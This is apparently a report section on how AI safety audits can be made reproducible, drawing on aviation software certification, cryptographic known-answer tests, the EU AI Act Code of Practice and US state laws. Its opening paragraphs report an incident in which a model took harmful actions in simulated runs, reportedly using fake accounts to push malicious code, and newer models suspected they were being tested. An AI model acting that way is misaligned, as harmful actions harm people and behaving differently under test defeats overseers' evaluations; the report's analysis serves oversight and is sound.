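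Both investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the newer Anthropic models suspected a test much more often. More runs of the same 100 challenges would not show which explanation is right. Investigators would have to make the simulations harder to recognize and see whether the newer models' attack rates rose.

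The simulation also greatly affects the rate of harmful actions. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports a separate Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with 0.3% in the institute's challenges. Both figures can be correct because the tests and definitions of harm differ, but a developer who quoted only the lower one would give a very incomplete picture.

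The agreement between the two investigations is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected investigators would be. Anthropic and UK AISI worked from the same transcripts and discussed their findings during the investigations. Each also had a stake in the explanation, since Anthropic made the model and UK AISI set up the faulty test. The summary *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but a reviewer with no part in the event deserves more weight. UK AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for such a review.

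## What certifiers and regulators accept as proof, and when it expires

A regulator who receives an audit report must decide whether to rely on it and for how long. Regulators of aircraft and cryptographic equipment have made such decisions about software for decades. Some of their requirements suit AI audits, but many assume a complete description of correct behaviour, which no language model has.

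### Aircraft software has to do more than pass tests

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main guidance for software on aircraft. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts it as one way, though not the only way, to meet its rules, according to the agency's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). Each program gets a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) describes a scale from A, where people could die and the aircraft could be lost, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The developer must meet every objective for the program's level and produce evidence that it has.

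Testing alone cannot show that a program fails on fewer than one flight in a billion, so DO-178C also covers how the developer built and checked it. Suppose the autopilot is required to disconnect when the pilot pulls the controls hard enough. The developer has to link this requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. Each test and piece of code must also link back to a requirement. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* calls this bidirectional traceability. Reviewers can use it to find untested requirements and code that doesn't serve any requirement.

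Some checks need independence, meaning someone other than the author does them. Ansys' *What is DO-178C* notes that the guidance specifies which objectives need independence at each level. The developer must also control versions. For software that crews can load in the field, the FAA wants a way to verify the part number once the software is on the aircraft, and protection against corrupted or partial loading.

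If a team relies on a software tool to find errors and nobody checks its output, the team also has to qualify the tool, which means showing that it works for that purpose. Otherwise, a fault in the tool could let a dangerous error through.

### Known-answer tests

Certifiers of cryptographic modules can use a much simpler test. A laboratory gives the module a fixed input and compares its output with the published answer. For example, the SHA-256 digest of the letters "abc" begins with ba7816bf. A module fails if even one bit of its digest is wrong. The test works because the standard defines the correct output for every possible input.

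Cryptographers test random number generators in two parts. They give the software part a fixed seed and require it to produce the exact expected sequence. They test the physical source of randomness statistically for signs that it has become stuck or biased.

An AI audit can be divided in the same way. The auditor can write known-answer tests for the code around the model. These would feed the harness stored replies with agreed scores and check that it extracts, labels and counts them correctly. Such a test might have caught the answer-extraction fault that lowered Singapore's mathematics score in the first international exercise. The auditor cannot write down the right reply to each request, so testing the model's behaviour still requires repeated trials and a margin.

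### Which demands carry over to AI audits

| Demand on aircraft software | Equivalent in an AI audit | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Link requirements to tests | Link each prohibited topic to the requests that test it | Yes |
| Link requirements to code | Link each refusal rule to the weights that carry it out | No, because nobody can yet do this reliably |
| Run tests that exercise all the code | Run tests that use all the weights | No, because in many models a single reply uses nearly all of them |
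| Check independently | Use outside auditors and blind reviewers | Yes |
| Control versions | Publish digests of the weights, system prompt and filters | Yes |
| Qualify tools | Measure the errors of the harness and judge model | Yes, but with error rates instead of exact answers |

The demands that fail do so because developers train a model instead of writing its rules line by line. Many developers publish a specification of how the model should behave, and the EU rules discussed below call for one that lists the topics on which the model should refuse requests. An auditor can match each listed topic to test requests and find topics that nobody tested. But the list does not define the right response to every request, so passing all the tests does not show that the model meets the specification.

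The rule about tools also applies to judge models. Suppose a judge flags 24 of 3,200 replies, all correctly. The upper 95% bound on the flagged rate is about 1.05%, which is under the 1.5% limit in the running claim about prohibited answers. But if the judge catches only a share *s* of prohibited answers, the bound on the true rate is 1.05%/*s*, so the claim holds only if *s* is at least 70%. Showing this with 95% confidence would require the judge to catch about 78 of 100 replies that people have already found to be prohibited. Each bound carries a 5% risk of error, so a cautious regulator would ask for a higher confidence level in both.

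A qualification of this kind covers one judge version, one set of instructions and one kind of reply. The FAA likewise asks developers who modify a tool to work out what qualification it then needs.

### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to fulfil them. Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three components.

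| Component | Meaning in the Code | Examples of how to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting, without flaws in method that could undermine them | Large enough samples, reruns under varied conditions, inspection of transcripts, blinded reviewers |
| External validity | Results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test | A record of how the test differs from real use, and varied test environments |
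| Reproducibility | The same data, code, techniques and conditions give consistent results, so that others can validate them | Repetition by third parties, secure release of test materials to the EU's AI Office, public tools and standards |

The definition of reproducibility requires consistent results, not exact replay. But it sets no margin, so the parties are left to argue about whether rates of 0.8% and 1.6% are consistent. It also specifies the same input data, so a developer could satisfy it with a figure that holds only for one list of requests. Whether the figure holds for new requests would then be a question of external validity.

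The examples are also alternatives, so a developer could point to its use of public tools even if nobody outside the company had repeated the test. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offers more detailed practices for all three components, from design to documentation, but they are suggestions.

Signatories must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a fault affected 5% of the transcripts, five random samples would miss it 77% of the time. The Office can ask for more samples and usually should.

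The terms for outside evaluators are more specific:

- **Who they are.** They need expertise in the risk, experience of model evaluation and adequate information security. They must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, though the Code does not say when a fee becomes dependence.
- **What they get.** They should have adequate access, information and computing power, including enough for reruns. Where appropriate, access covers reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards.
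- **How long they have.** The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, which is far more than the few days that some testers have been getting.
- **Who sees their tests.** The developer may not store or analyse the test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission.

A developer can skip outside evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It can also skip them if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

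Once a model is released, the Code requires its developer to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, with the same exemption for similarly safe models. If these evaluators follow certain rules, the developer may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. The developer's disclosure procedure can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in cases such as when publishing a finding would materially increase the risk. This is better than a contract that requires the developer's approval, but the exception could cover many of the most important findings.

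The Code covers models, but the running claim concerns a chat product with its own instructions and filters. Although developers should consider the software around their models, a report that satisfies the Code might still describe a version that the public never uses.

### How far the EU has enforced it

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also fine a provider just for refusing a request for information.

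According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model under the act if the information it requested is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The office may appoint independent experts. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) describes the detailed rules, which took effect on 10 August and cover the choice of experts and the technical means of access. The law firm CMS reported that the draft rules would allow the Commission to demand access to source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. With the weights, the Commission's experts could recompute a developer's stored outputs to check whether they came from the named model.

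The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents.

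These steps still depend largely on what developers choose to report. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers argue that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. A small team can read reports and demand files, but it could repeat only a few large tests.

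### American duties to audit

No general American law requires developers to have their safety claims independently reproduced. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 does not require an outside audit or set a standard for repeating a test, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a repeated test could help expose a violation.

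New York's RAISE Act came closer to requiring repeatable evidence. The version legislators passed in June 2025 required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and to keep these records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, which doesn't require such records. The June wording is still a useful model for other legislatures because it requires enough detail for replication without prescribing which tests to use.

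MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that the sponsors of two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, were amending them so that the bills would work together on standards for independent assessments. Whitford (2026) describes state and federal proposals for third-party auditors of advanced models. One pending federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme.

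A legal duty to audit may achieve little if it is badly drafted. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools, which required audits but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law presents audits and severe-risk evaluations as a list of obligations, when they are a sequence with unstated prerequisites. An audit duty would have this problem if it took effect before anyone had defined a testable claim or a qualified auditor.

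The federal government has clearer rules for the AI it uses. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) explains that agencies must test high-impact systems under realistic conditions before deployment and monitor them afterwards. Their contracts must allow this testing and monitoring. Private buyers have no such protection. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly accepted a licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product before last-minute negotiations removed the clause. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) summarizes a law that requires the Defense Department to assess its major AI systems by 2028. A government that buys from the leading developers could use its contracts to demand frozen versions and complete logs without waiting for a new law.

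### Who checks the auditors

Accreditation is a formal decision that an organization is competent and impartial enough to do a particular kind of assessment. An accreditation body typically examines the organization's methods, staff and records, watches some of its work, and returns periodically. It does not vouch for each product the organization assesses.

The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House does not say who qualifies as an assessor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment through audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and independent review of assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from such rules, but nothing in the accord as Desai describes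 it would stop a developer from hiring the firm that designed its safeguards to assess them.

Existing accreditation may not cover the skills these audits need. An accountancy firm may be excellent at checking whether a company follows its procedures but unable to get a prohibited answer out of a model. A specialist in attacking models may know little about evidence or conflicts of interest. Desai accepts that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of a system. For the running claim, an accreditation body could give each applicant a model with a known fault, such as a filter secretly turned off for one category of request, and see whether the applicant finds it. This would complement the scoring test on stored replies described earlier.

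### Who should write the standards

Developers are already helping to write standards. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria that third parties can check. Developers know their systems best, and common criteria would let one country's authorities use another's audit. But developers also have an interest in criteria that their own products already meet.

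*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that industry-led standards lack credibility and that regulation often becomes a static barrier. It proposes an independent board mandated to maintain audit standards and keep consulting the people affected. It notes that nuclear energy, aviation, accounting and medicines all have independent bodies of some kind. The board would also examine how developers build and train models, because a fault such as tampered training data may be impossible to see in the finished product.

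Independence would be hard to secure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raises concerns about conflicts of interest in a proposed industry-funded American body. It also asks whether developers could refuse to give the body access. A board that depended on voluntary fees and access could lose both after its first severe report. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that companies have captured standards and regulators in other industries, including pharmaceuticals.

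The main objection to any fixed standard, which Manheim and colleagues raise themselves, is that it will soon be out of date. A standard written for ChatGPT at its launch would have been inadequate a year later, after the product gained new models and the ability to handle images. In early 2023, the program AutoGPT turned models that could only write text into agents that pursued multi-step plans, which no earlier audit had tested for.

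This objection applies strongly to fixed lists of requests, attacks and dangerous abilities, but much less to rules of procedure. Setting the decision rule in advance, keeping every output and counting related requests as one group were sound practices before ChatGPT existed. Such rules have also lasted a long time in aviation, where the FAA in 2017 still let established developers use processes based on DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, for new software.

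Manheim and colleagues would rather empower auditors than create standard auditing procedures, but reproducibility requires some standard procedures. If every auditor chose a different interval method and scoring rule, nobody could tell whether two results differed because of the model. A board could keep a short, stable set of procedural rules, revise the test content every few months, and keep part of that content secret.

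### A reading order for the regulator

A regulator can save time by first checking for faults that make the rest of the report irrelevant. A rejected result does not support the claim, but it is not evidence that the model is unsafe.

| Step | What to read | Reject the result if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The claim, decision rule and date of registration | Anyone set the limit, the definition of failure or the rule after seeing results |
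| 2 | The auditor's qualifications, income and contract | The auditor helped design the safeguards, or the developer chose which results to publish |
| 3 | The system's version, settings, filters and digests | The evidence does not connect the tested system with the one in the claim |
| 4 | The numbers of planned, completed, repeated and excluded trials | Unexplained trials could change the verdict |
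| 5 | The source of the requests, and which ones are related | The developer could have seen them, or too few are independent |
| 6 | Human checks of the judge model | The judge's likely errors could push the rate above the limit |
| 7 | A random sample of transcripts, and the suspicious ones | A shortcut, broken task or recognized test could explain the result |
| 8 | The failure count and confidence bound, recalculated | The upper bound is at or above the limit |
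| 9 | The comparison with the developer's result | The results differ by more than the agreed margin, and the cause could reverse the verdict |
| 10 | Changes and incidents since the test | The developer has made a change that voids the result |

An auditor can repair some faults, such as trial counts that don't add up because someone left out a file, by supplying what's missing. But if the decision rule was chosen after the results came in, the auditor has to run a new test because the same data can't fix the problem.

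In a hypothetical report, an auditor finds 24 prohibited answers in 3,200 trials and concludes that the claim is supported. The report passes the first four steps, and its bound of about 1.05% would pass step 8. At step 5, the regulator learns that the auditor wrote 160 requests and had a language model rephrase each one 20 times. All 24 prohibited answers came from two of the 160 originals, 12 from each.

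The standard error is about 0.53 percentage points when calculated from the variation between the 160 groups, compared with 0.15 if all the requests were independent. A rough upper bound is then about 1.6%, so the claim is undecided. The report's count and arithmetic were correct, so the regulator would have missed the problem if it had started with the result.

The regulator should also recalculate at least one figure in every report from the raw files. Auditors who expect this have a reason to keep the files in order. Aviation developers have a similar reason, because the FAA can ask for any of the data that supports their case.

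### Changes that void a result

An audit result applies to the system the auditor tested. For aircraft software, the FAA requires a change impact analysis before a developer modifies an approved program. The developer identifies the changes, works out what they could affect, and repeats whatever verification the analysis calls for. The original approval may cover a new installation of unchanged software, but only after a check for safety problems in earlier use.

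The same analysis is harder for a language model because the effects of a change are hard to confine. An engineer can often show that new code for a cabin display cannot affect the autopilot. Nobody can show in this way that further training on legal documents will leave answers about chemistry alone. The presumption should therefore be stricter, and for the running claim it might work like this:

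| Change | Effect on the result | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| New or further-trained weights, or compression of the old ones | Void | A full test with new requests |
| New system prompt, temperature or default reasoning effort | Void | A full test with new requests |
| An input filter removed or altered | Void | A full test with new requests |
| An output filter altered | Suspended | Running the new filter on stored, unfiltered replies |
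| New tools, memory or control code in the product | Void | A full test through the new harness |
| New chips or serving software | Suspended | Recomputing a sample of outputs, plus some new trials |
| An error found in the audit's scoring code or judge | Suspended | Rescoring the stored replies |
| An error found in what the audit's harness sent to the model | Void | New trials with the corrected harness |
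| A newly published attack | Stands for plain requests, void for claims about resisting attacks | A test with the new attack |

Even when a developer considers an edit to the system prompt too small to justify a full test, testing the claim again usually takes fewer trials than showing that the edit made no difference. At a true rate near 1%, a fresh test of the claim takes about 3,200 trials, while the equivalence test described earlier takes about 6,800 trials of each version. The exceptions are changes whose effects the auditor can calculate from stored replies, which is another reason to keep those replies in full.

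The EU Code is looser. Developers must update their report to the AI Office if they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined the case for the model's safety. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, serious incidents, and developments that weaken the external validity of earlier tests. If a deliberate change triggers the update, the developer must complete a full new assessment before releasing the change.

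Much depends on the word "materially", which the developer interprets first. Suppose a new filter raises the rate of prohibited answers from 0.8% to 1.4%. The developer could call this immaterial because the rate is still below 1.5%. But the old audit no longer supports the claim that the rate is below 1.5%, and a new audit would need a very large sample to support it because the true rate is now so close to that limit.

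To qualify for the exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models, a new model must score no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin, on benchmarks of general and risk-related capability. But a model can have the same abilities as its predecessor and refuse less often. The new model must also have no known differences in safeguards or behaviour that would materially increase the risk, but a developer that has not measured refusal rates may not know of any. The Code limits gradual decline by requiring the older model to have completed a full assessment itself or to have been on the market before the Code appeared, so a developer cannot simply build a long chain of exempt models.

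### Expiry dates and repeated audits

A result should also expire after a set time, even if nobody has reported a change, because the developer may not have noticed one and attackers keep learning. Under the EU Code, developers must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They are exempt if the model counts as similarly safe, if its abilities and behaviour have not changed, or if a more capable model will replace it within a month. Desai mentions a commercial scheme for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter. Six months seems a reasonable maximum for the running claim, with a small batch of new trials each month to detect changes earlier.

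Frequent audits also give developers repeated chances to pass by luck. A developer who releases 12 versions in a year, each exactly at the 1.5% limit, has a 46% chance of getting at least one through tests with a 5% error rate. The regulator can require a higher confidence level for each test or assess all the year's results together, including the failures.

Audit records need to be kept after the result expires. The EU Code requires developers to keep documentation for at least 10 years after a model goes on the market, including detailed descriptions of its architecture, evaluations and safeguards. The list does not include a working copy of the model, so an investigator who looks into an accident five years later could read how the developer tested the system but might be unable to test it again. Storing the weights costs little compared with training them, but someone must also protect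 them from theft and preserve the software needed to run them.

The best time to agree on when an audit result expires is before the test. The EU Code calls for developers to state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold, and an audit report can do the same. For the claim in the running example, the audit report could give an expiry date, list the changes in the table, and require the developer to tell the auditor before making any of them. If the developer then changes a filter without notice, the regulator can treat the result as void from the date of the change, whatever the new failure rate is.
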